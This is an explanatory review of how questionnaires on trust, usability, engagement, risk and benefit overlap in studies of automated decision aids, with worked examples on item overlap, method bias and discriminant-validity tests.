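# How perceived usability and engagement affect measured trust, risk and benefit in studies of automated decision aids

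## What studies of decision aids measure

A decision aid is an automated system that recommends a choice, which a person can accept or reject. Examples include route planners, programs that suggest diagnoses to doctors, and chatbots that help customers pick insurance policies. To find out which design works better for people, researchers commonly build two versions of an aid, let participants use them, and then ask how much they trust each version and how risky and useful it seems. These ratings make up most of the evidence. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how design affects trust. In 24 of them, researchers measured trust only by asking participants about it, and in two, only by observing behaviour. Twelve of the 33 papers did not define trust.

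Suppose a bank tests two versions of an aid that advises people on loans. Both run the same calculation and recommend the same loan to any given borrower. One shows the recommendation in a table with the interest rate, monthly payment and total cost. The other presents it in a chat window, where the borrower types questions and reads replies in full sentences. Participants give the chat version higher trust ratings.

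Both versions give identical advice, so better advice cannot explain the difference. Participants may still have believed that the chat version's advice was better, perhaps because they took fluent prose for a sign of competence. They may also have rated the chat generously because it was less work or more enjoyable. Or the chat may have been more transparent, meaning that its interface showed more of the reasons for a recommendation and its expected results. Participants who used it would then have had better grounds for trusting the same advice. Researchers would informally call ease of use a "confound" here, meaning something other than the feature under study that differs between the two versions and could account for the result. The word also has a strict sense, which matters later in deciding whether an analyst should adjust for usability at all.

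Real comparisons look much like this invented example. *CourseQ* (2021) compared a baseline interface for a university course recommender with one that added an interactive visualisation and explanations. Participants interacted significantly more with the second interface. In the statistical model, more interaction and a stronger impression of transparency were each associated with more trust, and the visualisation had no significant direct effect on trust once these two factors were accounted for. Whether that counts as a gain in trust or as a by-product of a livelier interface depends on what "trust" means.

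### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. Vulnerability means that the individual has something to lose, and uncertainty means that the outcome is not already clear. A borrower who could quickly check that a decision aid had recommended the cheapest loan on the market would not need to trust the aid.

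Lee and See define trust as an attitude, which distinguishes it from reliance, meaning acting on the system's advice. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a borrower believes that the aid has served other people well, comes to trust it, intends to take its advice, and then relies on it by signing for the loan.

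Other researchers define trust as an intention. In 1995, the organisational psychologists Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) illustrate how attitude and intention can differ with a driver who says that she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour but stays on her usual road. She reports a trusting attitude, but her driving shows that she does not intend to rely on the system. They point out that a question such as "To what degree do you trust the AI?" captures only the attitude. Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude is therefore a better fit for a study that collects ratings. It also keeps trust separate from workload and self-confidence, which also affect behaviour and would be counted as part of trust if trust were defined as behaviour.

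People can rely on a decision aid more or less than their trust in it would suggest. A loan officer who thinks highly of an aid's advice may still decide cases herself if the aid takes several minutes to load each file and she has a queue at her desk. Lee and See note that operators may lack the time to engage automation that they trust, or may find that the effort outweighs the benefit. A colleague who considers the aid error-prone may accept every recommendation because he has sixty applications to clear by five o'clock. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), a paper on AI tools that restructure program code, allows for such cases in its model of trust, where situational factors with no direct link to trust can change reliance both before and during use.

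Reported trust and agreement with an aid's advice tend to rise together, though weakly. In an experiment reported in *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people judged whether fifteen university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right in eleven of the cases. Afterwards they filled in a trust questionnaire. The correlation between reported trust and the rate of agreement with the advice was 0.25, so differences in one accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlation may be weak partly because a participant who would have reached the same answer alone agrees with the aid whether she trusts it or not.

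Trustworthiness is how well a system deserves trust, whatever its users think, so it differs from both trust and reliance. Part of it is automation reliability, the share of cases in which the aid's output is correct, which is the same for the table and the chat by construction. Lee and See call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A higher trust rating for the chat version is therefore an improvement if the table's users trusted sound advice too little, but if their trust was about right, the chat's users trust the aid too much. We cannot tell which is the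 case from the ratings alone, because no point on a seven-point scale corresponds to an aid that is correct 80 per cent of the time.

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The amount of reliance is a poor substitute for this measure. Suppose the loan aid is correct in 80 of 100 cases, and two officers each accept 80 of its recommendations. The first accepts exactly the 80 correct ones and so responds appropriately in all 100 cases. The second accepts at random, which on average means accepting 64 of the correct recommendations and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, and so responds appropriately in only 68 cases. A third officer who accepted every recommendation without reading it would respond appropriately in 80 cases.

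### Usability, engagement, risk and benefit

Perceived usability is a user's rating of how easy and efficient a system is to use. A borrower can find an aid's chat window effortless to use and still find its advice poor. *Designing Trustworthy User Interfaces for the Voluntary Carbon Market* (2022) separates ease of use (the effort a user feels when working with a system) from visual design (its aesthetic appeal) and content design (whether people find the information useful and easy to understand). Changing an aid from a table to a chat probably alters all three, so a researcher who asks only whether the aid was easy to use will miss the effect of better wording or a more attractive screen.

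A design change can also affect trust ratings without a visible change in usability ratings. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) reports an experiment in which the automation showed little information about its reasoning, a lot, or as much as the participant chose. Participants rated trust, usability and workload separately. Trust was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher when they could choose than when the display was fixed at the low level, while usability ratings showed no overall difference between the conditions. The trust effect was small and only just reached statistical significance, and finding no difference in usability does not prove that the versions were equally usable. Still, it would be wrong to assume that every gain in trust ratings reflects better usability.

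Engagement is how absorbed, interested and rewarded a user feels while using a system. People easily confuse it with the mental effort the system demands, but one can be high while the other is low. A tax return takes a lot of effort and absorbs almost nobody, while a stream of short videos can hold someone's attention for an hour with hardly any effort. The loan chat might be more engaging than the table and also harder work, because the borrower has to think of questions and type them. If participants spent longer with the chat or exchanged more messages with it, either engagement or effort could be the reason.

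Engagement is also distinct from trust. *Exploring chatbot trust* (2023) treats interaction as vital to engagement, and trust as mainly a judgement about the quality of the service. A borrower might enjoy talking to an aid whose advice she would never take. Lee and See use "engage" in a different sense. By the "effort to engage" automation, they mean the trouble of switching it on or setting it up, not absorption in using it.

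Perceived risk and perceived benefit are a user's judgements of the harm and the good that may come from using the aid or from following its advice. The borrower may fear that following the advice will leave her with a loan she cannot repay, or that using the aid will leak her salary details. She may hope to get a lower interest rate by following the advice, or to save an evening by using the aid. If the chat version saves her that time and the table does not, she is right to give the chat a higher benefit rating.

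Studies differ in what they mean by "perceived risk". Wisniewski and colleagues, following Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, use it for the gains and losses that a person expects without the aid's help, and say that people decide whether to trust the aid by weighing its perceived trustworthiness against this risk. In this sense, a borrower who is sure she would choose badly alone perceives a high risk, which pushes her towards the aid. If perceived risk instead means the danger she sees in using the aid, a high risk pushes her away from it. Two papers that use these different definitions could therefore correctly report opposite effects of perceived risk on reliance.

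### Where the interface enters models of trust

Much of the research draws on two models of trust, which differ in how much importance they give the interface. In the older one, by Lee and See, trust has three bases. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably and predictably. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended. A borrower might trust the loan aid because its past advice turned out well, because it weighs income against debts in a way that makes sense to her, or because she thinks the bank built it to help customers rather than to sell its most profitable loan.

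People can distinguish these bases of trust when researchers ask about each one. Lee and See describe an earlier experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust on three scales. Changes in system performance explained more of the variation in the performance rating than in the other two, and the presence of a fault affected the process rating most.

Users rarely observe an algorithm directly, so they learn about all three bases through a display. Lee and See therefore place the display between the automation and the user's beliefs, and list interface features alongside reputation and gossip as influences on those beliefs. Users can process the information by reasoning about it, by assigning the system to a familiar category, or by responding emotionally, and in this model feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse. Features with no obvious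 link to what a system can do could therefore affect users' beliefs about it. In one online survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as speed of response, a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. Lee and See also warn that speech which makes a computer a conversational partner may lead people to attribute human characteristics to it and expect too much of it. A similar concern applies to typed chat.

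The interface can also affect reliance after trust has formed. In Lee and See's model, trust combines with workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the automation to produce an intention to rely on it, and a shortage of time may then prevent the person from acting on that intention. An awkward table could therefore reduce reliance without changing trust, at least at first. In the model, reliance also affects trust, because people who do not use an aid learn little about what it can do and their trust has little chance to grow. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) describes another feedback loop, in which the display shapes trust and existing trust affects which information people select and how they interpret it.

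The second model comes from *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015), a review of 101 papers with 127 studies that has the same main title as Lee and See's. It sorts the variation in people's trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the setting, such as the difficulty and risk of the task, and on the person's temporary state, such as mood and attention. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. Some of it forms before first use, from the system's reputation or experience with similar products, and the rest develops during use as the person watches the system perform.

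Interface features belong mainly to this last part. According to the summary of Hoff and Bashir's model in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024), appearance and communication style affect trust only to the extent that users believe they affect performance. For the loan aid, this means that the chat raises trust by making people think the advice is better. Lee and See's model also allows a more direct route through feeling. A study would distinguish the two models if participants rated the versions equally accurate and still trusted the chat more, a result that Hoff and Bashir's model, read this way, has difficulty explaining.

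Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, object that Hoff and Bashir do not clearly separate the situational and learned layers of trust, and that researchers who use the terms interchangeably have confused the literature. They prefer to distinguish the expectations people bring to a system from the adjustments they make through experience with it. They cite a road study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, for the first time. Over ten drives in two months, the drivers' trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. If trust in a loan aid develops in a similar way, a single fifteen-minute session measures it while it is still changing fast, when participants have seen much of the interface but very little of how the advice turns out.

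## Where the questionnaires overlap

After a session with a decision aid, participants usually fill in several questionnaires. They rate short statements, called items, on a five- or seven-point scale. The researcher averages the ratings and reports the result as a score for trust, usability or engagement. Papers often report the score without the items, and a questionnaire's name doesn't reliably show what its items cover. Some trust questionnaires include items about ease of use, and some usability questionnaires include items about something close to trust.

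*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 30 scales for aspects of trust in technology. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) reports that established researchers tend to use whichever scale they already know, while the lack of standards has led many others to write their own.

### Items that fit two constructs

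The most common trust questionnaire in research on AI comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). Five of the questionnaire's twelve items express distrust ("The system is deceptive") and seven express trust ("The system is dependable"). Most items concern the system's character or performance, so a more convenient interface should change the answers only if it changes what people think of the aid. The last item, "I am familiar with the system", is an exception. A borrower may feel familiar with an easy chat window after five minutes, whatever she thinks of its advice. In Jian and colleagues' preliminary study, raters judged the word "familiarity" unrelated to trust, but the researchers kept it because earlier questionnaires had used it. A larger group of raters then placed it among the five words most related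 to trust in automated systems.

Madsen and Gregor's human-computer trust scale, published in 2000, overlaps much more with usability. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* lists its 25 items, five each for perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. One understandability item, "It is easy to follow what the system does", would fit into a usability questionnaire unchanged. Another, about knowing how to get advice next time, is close to ease of learning. The attachment items include "I like using the system for decision making", which is close to engagement.

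Such items arguably belong in a trust questionnaire, since a person who cannot follow what an aid does has weaker grounds for trusting it. But they make trust scores hard to compare when two interfaces differ in ease of use. If the loan chat raises the ratings of three understandability items and three attachment items by one point each, and leaves the other 19 unchanged, the average over all 25 items rises by 6/25, or 0.24 points. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of one point, this increase is about as large as the trust effect in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, and it could appear even if no borrower changed her mind about the advice.

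Other trust scales have similar items. A scale by Chien and colleagues, reprinted in the same supplement, includes "GPS is user-friendly" as a trust item. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists the items of a widely cited scale by Körber, including "The system state was always clear to me". A better display could raise that rating even if the automation stayed the same.

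Usability questionnaires can also measure trust. The System Usability Scale (SUS), which Brooke published in 1996, has ten items about a system's ease of use, including "I felt very confident using the system". That wording is close to Jian and colleagues' trust item, "I am confident in the system". A borrower could agree with the SUS item because she always knew which button to press, or because she believed the recommendation.

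The User Experience Questionnaire of Laugwitz, Held and Schrepp (2008) has a more obvious naming problem. It consists of 26 pairs of opposite terms, such as "boring" and "exciting", and one of its six scales is called "dependability". The four pairs in that scale contrast predictable with unpredictable, supportive with obstructive, secure with not secure, and meeting expectations with not meeting them. The developers wanted to measure whether users feel in control of the interaction. A chat window that responds predictably to every click could therefore score well on dependability while recommending bad loans. A reader who remembers "The system is dependable" from the Jian scale could easily mistake this score for a measure of trust.

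Engagement scores can include usability by design. The short form of the User Engagement Scale, published by O'Brien, Cairns and Hall in 2018, has three items each for focused attention, perceived usability, aesthetic appeal and reward. The usability items describe the application as frustrating, confusing and taxing, so researchers reverse these ratings before averaging. Usability therefore makes up a quarter of the overall score. Researchers who treat usability and overall engagement as separate influences on trust count some of the same experience twice, which they can avoid by scoring the four subscales separately.

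Perceived risk has a similar place in the Human-Computer Trust Scale, which Gulati, Sousa and Lamas (2019) presented in *Design, development and evaluation of a human-computer trust scale*. This is a different questionnaire from Madsen and Gregor's, despite the similar name. *It Brought the Model to Life* (2025), a study of interactive models for people who are blind or have low vision, used a twelve-item version with three items on risk. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, use a revised version with nine items on competence, benevolence, perceived risk and structural assurance (the belief that legal, contractual or physical safeguards protect users). The trust score is the mean of all the items. Usability is also part of the scale, at least in theory, because Sousa and Kalju (2022), in *Modeling Trust in COVID-19 Contact-Tracing Apps Using the Human-Computer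 Trust Scale*, define competence as the "ease of use" of a system that users perceive to perform its tasks accurately.

Including risk makes sense if trust means a willingness to be vulnerable. But the total score then can't be used to study how perceived risk affects trust, because the total includes the risk ratings and will correlate with them by construction. If a trust score averages four uncorrelated subscales with equal spread, each subscale correlates at 1/√4 = 0.50 with the total. If one of those subscales is risk, reversed for scoring, a researcher would find a correlation of −0.50 between perceived risk and "trust" even though risk was unrelated to the other three subscales.

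Perceived benefit overlaps with both trust and usability. Chien and colleagues' trust scale includes "GPS enables me to accomplish tasks more quickly", which nearly matches an item in the standard measure of a technology's usefulness. UMUX-LITE, a two-item usability questionnaire, pairs "This system is easy to use" with "This system's capabilities meet my requirements". Lah, Lewis and Šumak (2020), in *Perceived Usability and the Modified Technology Acceptance Model*, point out that the second item resembles a measure of usefulness. In their three surveys of people rating familiar software, usability scores tended to correlate more strongly with ease of use than with usefulness, so respondents distinguish usability from usefulness to some extent.

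| Item | Questionnaire | What else a rating could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| "I am familiar with the system" | Jian and colleagues (trust) | Ease of learning |
| "The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome" | Jian and colleagues (distrust) | Perceived risk |
| "It is easy to follow what the system does" | Madsen and Gregor (trust) | Perceived usability, transparency |
| "I like using the system for decision making" | Madsen and Gregor (trust) | Engagement |
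| "It is risky to interact with the model" | Human-Computer Trust Scale | Perceived risk |
| "I felt very confident using the system" | System Usability Scale | Trust |
| "I think that I would like to use this system frequently" | System Usability Scale | Engagement, intention to rely |
| Unpredictable / predictable | User Experience Questionnaire (dependability) | Trust |
| "I found this Application X confusing to use" | User Engagement Scale, short form | Perceived usability |
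| "Using Application X was worthwhile" | User Engagement Scale, short form | Perceived benefit |

A researcher can check how much the overlapping items matter by scoring the trust scale with and without them. If the chat's advantage over the table disappears without them, the result mostly reflected usability. If the advantage remains, overlapping wording cannot explain it, although a good impression of the interface could still have raised the ratings of the other items.

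### One trust score or two

Jian and colleagues built their scale from judgements about words. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English sorted 138 words by their relation to trust. Another 120 people rated how closely 96 words related to trust or distrust, and a further 30 people rated the similarity of every pair from a shortlist of 30 words. Jian and colleagues then grouped similar words and wrote a statement for each group. No participant rated a system they had just used. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database note that the developers did not report how they turned words into statements, and that it is unclear whether they tested the statements as questionnaire items. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and wrote that it still needed validation.

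They also concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, which would justify reverse-scoring the five distrust items and averaging all twelve. Their evidence was a correlation of about −0.95 between how strongly a word related to trust and how strongly it related to distrust. Because this correlation is across words, it shows that words like "honesty" and "deception" have opposite meanings, not that people who trust a particular system are free of suspicion about it. A borrower might trust the loan aid's arithmetic and still suspect the bank of steering her towards its own products.

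Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the Jian scale on ratings of actual systems. In their online experiment, 1,485 US residents each watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated car, with one system performing well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one answered that 50 is bigger than 5000. The good car drove through a city without incident, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, participants completed the Jian scale, then questionnaires on mood and on trust in that situation.

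The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed grouping of items by underlying quality, or factor, reproduces the correlations in the data. A model with a single trust factor fitted badly. Its comparative fit index was 0.887, where the researchers wanted at least 0.95, and its error index (the RMSEA) was 0.157, where they wanted less than 0.06. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust was clearly better, at 0.952 and 0.103, though its error index still missed their threshold. They recommend reporting trust and distrust scores separately.

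Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, which is strong but well short of −0.95. The correlation is this strong partly because it pools responses to good and bad AI. The bad systems lowered trust and raised distrust for almost everyone, which alone produces a negative correlation. Among people who watched the same video, and so judged the same system, the correlation is only about −0.46, estimated from the means and standard deviations Scharowski and colleagues report for the four videos.

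Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that item wording could also explain the two factors. All the distrust items are negative statements and all the trust items are positive, and people often respond differently to the two kinds of wording. Lewis and Sauro (2017), in *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale*, found this pattern in 9,156 completed SUS questionnaires, where positive and negative items alternate. The comparative fit index was 0.799 for a single usability factor and 0.958 for separate factors for positive and negative items. Lewis and Sauro considered the split an uninteresting effect of wording and recommended keeping a single usability score.

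Two teams found much the same statistical pattern and drew opposite conclusions. Scharowski and colleagues use theory and the mood ratings to defend their conclusion that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Positive mood correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, and negative mood correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. This gives their conclusion some support, but the mood questionnaire also consists of positive and negative words. The same pattern would appear if people had one way of answering positive items and another way of answering negative ones. Whether distrust is a separate attitude remains open, but reporting two scores is still sensible because readers can combine them later.

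McGrath and colleagues also found two factors in a study where 270 people read descriptions of AI systems. The item "I am wary of the system" loaded on both factors. McGrath and colleagues still averaged all twelve items into one score, so two papers that report "trust on the Jian scale" may be reporting different quantities.

The experiment by Scharowski and colleagues also provides some evidence that trust can vary independently of perceived risk. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the car scenarios as much riskier than the chatbot scenarios, with averages of 64 and 27, but trust scores hardly differed between the two. Trust scores did differ greatly between good and bad systems, which supports using the scale to distinguish good automation from bad. However, participants watched the systems without using them, and the researchers did not measure usability or engagement, so the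 experiment does not show whether the scale can distinguish a trustworthy aid from a pleasant one.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the original version of the scale is skewed towards positive ratings, and counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. If the bias is the same for the loan table and the loan chat, it cancels out when a researcher subtracts one average from the other. It matters more for claims about absolute levels, such as "users trusted the aid", that rest on an average above the midpoint. It could also hide a real difference if the table and the chat both scored near the top of the scale. Scores were not that high in the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, where even the chatbot that got everything right averaged 4.57 out of 7 for trust.

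### Correlations that come from the method

Two scales with no overlapping items can still correlate because of how the researcher collected the answers, an effect called common method variance. In a typical study, the same person rates trust and usability within a few minutes, on the same seven-point format. Some people choose high numbers for almost any statement. Others are in a good mood, or remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent. If one such influence accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in each of two scores, and the scores have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.20.

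The problem affects trust research well beyond usability. In the first study by McGrath and colleagues, a statistical model in which trust was the only significant predictor explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in people's intentions to follow an AI system. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, reported trust explained about 6 per cent of the variance in how often people agreed with the advice. Method probably accounts for part of this gap, because McGrath and colleagues measured trust and intentions in one sitting, with similar statements and seven-point scales. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because the studies used different tasks and intentions should be closer to attitudes than behaviour is.

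Common method variance is a bigger problem for correlations than for comparisons between designs. If a researcher randomly assigns participants to the table or the chat, people who habitually agree with statements will end up in both groups in similar numbers and raise both averages about equally, so they will not create a difference between the versions. However, they will create a correlation between trust and usability within each group, which a researcher might wrongly use to argue that usability explains the difference in trust. A halo effect, where liking the chat raises ratings of unrelated qualities, is more serious because it can raise the average in one group only.

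One remedy is a marker variable, a rating, in the same format, of something that should be unrelated to the study. Participants in the loan experiment might rate how much they enjoy cooking. If this rating correlates at 0.10 with the others, response habits are the likely reason. In a simple version of the correction, which Lindell and Whitney proposed in 2001, the analyst subtracts the marker's correlation from the observed one and divides the result by one minus the marker's correlation. An observed correlation of 0.50 between trust and usability becomes (0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.44.

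Adjusting for an unrelated marker question, such as one about cooking, corrects for habits that affect every answer to a similar degree, such as choosing high numbers. It does not correct for a halo effect, because a borrower who enjoys the chat has no reason to rate cooking more highly. A marker that correlates with nothing therefore makes general response habits an unlikely source of shared bias in the ratings, but does not rule out other sources.

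Another option is to space out the questionnaires, for example by measuring usability straight after the session and trust the next day. Participants are then less likely to be in the same mood or to remember their earlier answers, but those who tend to agree with statements will still do so. The delay could also make a halo effect worse, since participants may forget details of the advice but keep a general impression of the aid. If they use the aid again in the meantime, their trust may really have changed.

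When spacing the questionnaires out is impractical, researchers can still control their order. Lah and colleagues rotated the order of their three questionnaires between participants in the PowerPoint survey, which spreads the influence of earlier questions evenly. Scharowski and colleagues always gave the Jian scale first so that the other questionnaires could not affect it. *It Brought the Model to Life* mixed items from different subscales to make their purpose less obvious. Mixing discourages participants from giving one answer to a block of similar statements, but they can still answer every item from the same overall impression.

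Mixing positive and negative items helps correct for the habit of agreeing. If half the items are positive and half negative, someone who agrees with everything scores near the middle instead of near the top. The Jian scale has seven positive and five negative items, so it corrects for the habit only partly, and not at all if the researcher reports trust and distrust separately. However, some participants misread negative items or miss the change of direction, and the answers can then split into two factors, as they did for the SUS. Lewis and Sauro recount that the developer of the standard usefulness and ease-of-use scales dropped his negative items for this reason. Mixed wording also does not remove a halo effect, because a borrower who likes the chat will agree that it is dependable and disagree that it is deceptive.

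### Testing whether two scales differ

A researcher who wants to treat trust and usability as separate variables needs evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that the two scales measure different things. The first step is to read the items. The usual statistical tests then check whether the correlation between the scales is too close to 1.

Confirmatory factor analysis can test whether participants answered the trust and usability items differently. It compares a model in which all the items reflect a single factor with one in which they reflect two factors that are free to correlate. If the two-factor model fits clearly better and the estimated correlation between the factors is well below 1, participants answered the two sets of items in partly different ways. The size of the correlation matters more than statistical significance, because in a large sample the two-factor model can fit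 significantly better even when the factors correlate at 0.97. The analyst can also let a suspect item, such as "It is easy to follow what the system does", load on both factors and see which loading is larger.

All three usability items in the short User Engagement Scale are worded negatively. If a researcher analyzes them together with trust items that are all worded positively, two factors may emerge because people answer negative statements differently. The researcher may then mistake this for proof that trust and usability are distinct.

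A simpler method starts from the ordinary correlation between the two scores. Random error in the answers pulls this correlation towards zero, so two scales can look more different than they are just because they are noisy. The standard correction uses their internal consistency, which is how closely the items of one scale agree with one another, usually expressed as Cronbach's alpha:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(alpha of scale 1 × alpha of scale 2)

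Suppose trust and usability scores correlate at 0.60 and both scales have an alpha of 0.85. The correlation corrected for measurement error is then 0.60 / √(0.85 × 0.85) = 0.71. If both alphas were only 0.65, the corrected correlation would be 0.92, and it would be hard to argue that the scales measure different things.

The correction depends on how well alpha estimates reliability. Razin and Feigh warn that alpha rises with the number of items and assumes that all items reflect the underlying quality equally strongly. They prefer omega, a related coefficient that needs fewer assumptions. A high alpha also doesn't prove that a scale measures one thing. The nine items of the revised Human-Computer Trust Scale cover four constructs, yet they had alphas of 0.81 and 0.86 in the two studies by Beltrão and colleagues. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scales are unrelated. Common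 method variance violates this assumption, and the correction then enlarges a correlation that was already too high.

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt introduced in 2015, applies a similar idea to individual items. It compares the average correlation between items from different scales with the average correlation between items from the same scale:

ratio = mean correlation between scales / √(mean correlation within scale 1 × mean correlation within scale 2)

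Suppose the trust items correlate with one another at 0.64 on average, the usability items with one another at 0.49, and the trust items with the usability items at 0.45. The geometric mean of the two within-scale correlations is √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56, so the ratio is 0.45 / 0.56 = 0.80. A ratio of 1 would mean that a trust item is about as closely related to the usability items as to the other trust items, allowing for how strongly the items within each scale correlate.

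The usual cut-off is 0.85, or 0.90 for constructs that are close in theory. Analysts often apply 0.85 to factor correlations as well. The example's value of 0.80 is below both cut-offs but still high. If it is read as a correlation, the two constructs share 64 per cent of their variance. It is also an estimate, and if its confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 0.88, the true value could plausibly be above 0.85.

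A single overlapping item can raise the ratio considerably. Suppose each scale in the example has four items, and one trust item, about ease of following the system, correlates at 0.65 with every usability item. The other three trust items must average about 0.38 for the mean correlation between the two scales' items to be 0.45. If the researcher drops the overlapping item and the correlations within the scales stay the same, the ratio falls from 0.80 to about 0.68.

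The result also depends on whether the analyst pools participants who saw different systems. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the Jian trust score and situational trust, and took the gap between 0.85 and 1 as a sign that the two differ. Correcting for measurement error, with the Jian scale's alpha of 0.94 and an assumed alpha of 0.90 for situational trust, raises the correlation to 0.92, which fails both cut-offs. But this correlation again comes from pooled ratings of good and bad systems. The published means and standard deviations imply an uncorrected correlation of about 0.73 among people who watched the same video. Pooling ratings of the loan table and the loan chat would cause the same problem if the chat raised both trust and usability. The analyst should calculate the correlation within each version, so that the effect of the design does not count as evidence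 that the scales measure the same thing.

Two constructs can be different even if a statistical test fails to separate them. The lengths of people's left and right legs correlate almost perfectly, but they are still separate quantities. Trust and usability may be impossible to tell apart in a study where every easy-to-use aid also gave good advice, but easy to distinguish once a researcher tests an awkward aid that is always right.

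Passing these tests shows that the scales differ, but not which one affects the other. The corrected correlation and the heterotrait-monotrait ratio stay the same if the analyst swaps the labels "trust" and "usability". A value of 0.80 could arise because an easy interface makes borrowers trust the advice, because borrowers who trust the advice forgive a clumsy interface, or because people who are comfortable with computers rate both highly.

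## Why ease of use changes trust ratings

Suppose borrowers find the loan chat easier to use than the table and also give it higher trust ratings, although both recommend the same loans. There are at least four possible explanations for the link. More than one can be true, but they lead to different predictions, so experiments can help tell them apart.

### Four explanations

Borrowers may treat ease of use as evidence of competent design. Few of them can check the calculation behind a recommendation, but a bank that designed its interface carefully may well have been careful with the calculation too. Zieglmeier and Lehene (2021), in *Designing Trustworthy User Interfaces*, count usability among the features that make software seem trustworthy and point out that laypeople often cannot verify a system's properties. Ease of use can also be a direct reason for trust, because an aid is less likely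 to help a borrower who keeps misreading its figures, however good its advice.

If borrowers treat ease of use as evidence about an aid's quality, it should affect their trust most when they know little else about the aid, and less once they have seen how its advice turns out. It should also matter less to borrowers who learn that the bank bought the chat window and the calculation from different suppliers.

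Another explanation is that the advice itself seems truer when it is easy to read. Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information "processing fluency". In a 1999 experiment, Reber and Schwarz showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", printed in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were somewhat more likely to judge a statement true if it was easy to read. Similarly, a borrower might believe a recommendation in smooth prose more readily than one they have to piece together from a table. If so, fluency should raise belief in wrong advice as well as right advice, even if the borrower draws no conclusion about the people who built the aid.

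*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) applies this concern to text written by AI and calls it the "Fluency Trap". Its experiment, with 81 participants, compared a control version of the interface with one that had a "Made with AI" banner and one that showed how many claims in the text had passed a check. The researchers made the false texts look as plausible as possible so that participants could not identify them by obvious faults. This is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it cannot measure how much fluency adds to trust, because the researchers did not vary fluency. Measuring that would require participants to read the same claims in smooth and in clumsy wording.

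With a halo effect, liking the chat window would be enough to raise the borrower's ratings even of unrelated qualities, such as the security of her salary details. She would not have to infer competence or feel that the advice is true. Her feelings may also affect her judgements of risk and benefit. If there is a halo effect, an attractive interface should raise trust even when it is no easier to use, and should also raise ratings of unrelated qualities.

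Lee and See give further examples of surface features that affect trust but are unrelated to capability. In one study they describe, readers trusted a research article more if it included a formal photograph of its author, and less if the photograph was informal. In another, more realistic images in a target-detection aid increased people's trust in its cues and their reliance on them. Lee and See also warn that added photographs can reduce trust if they make a page harder to use or if people see them as manipulative. These findings are consistent with a halo effect, but they do not rule out that people are inferring competence, since a reader might reasonably take a formal photograph as a weak sign that the author is a professional.

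Finally, the influence may run the other way, with the quality of the advice affecting the usability rating. A borrower who is happy with her loan may remember the process as smooth. Bad advice can also make an aid harder to use, because a borrower who has found one mistake has to check every later figure herself. If so, improving only the advice should raise usability ratings, and improving only the screens should do little for trust.

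### Correlations between trust and usability

In 2012, Acemyan and Kortum studied the relationship between trust and usability in consumer products and voting systems. *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, by Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski, cites this work as evidence that advertising or brand reputation may obscure the connection, since users of a familiar product do not base their trust only on their own experience with it. Reputation could also create an apparent connection where none exists, because people who admire a company may rate its products as both trustworthy and easy to use. A company with a large budget may also build products that really are more reliable and easier to use, in which case neither quality need influence people's judgement of the other.

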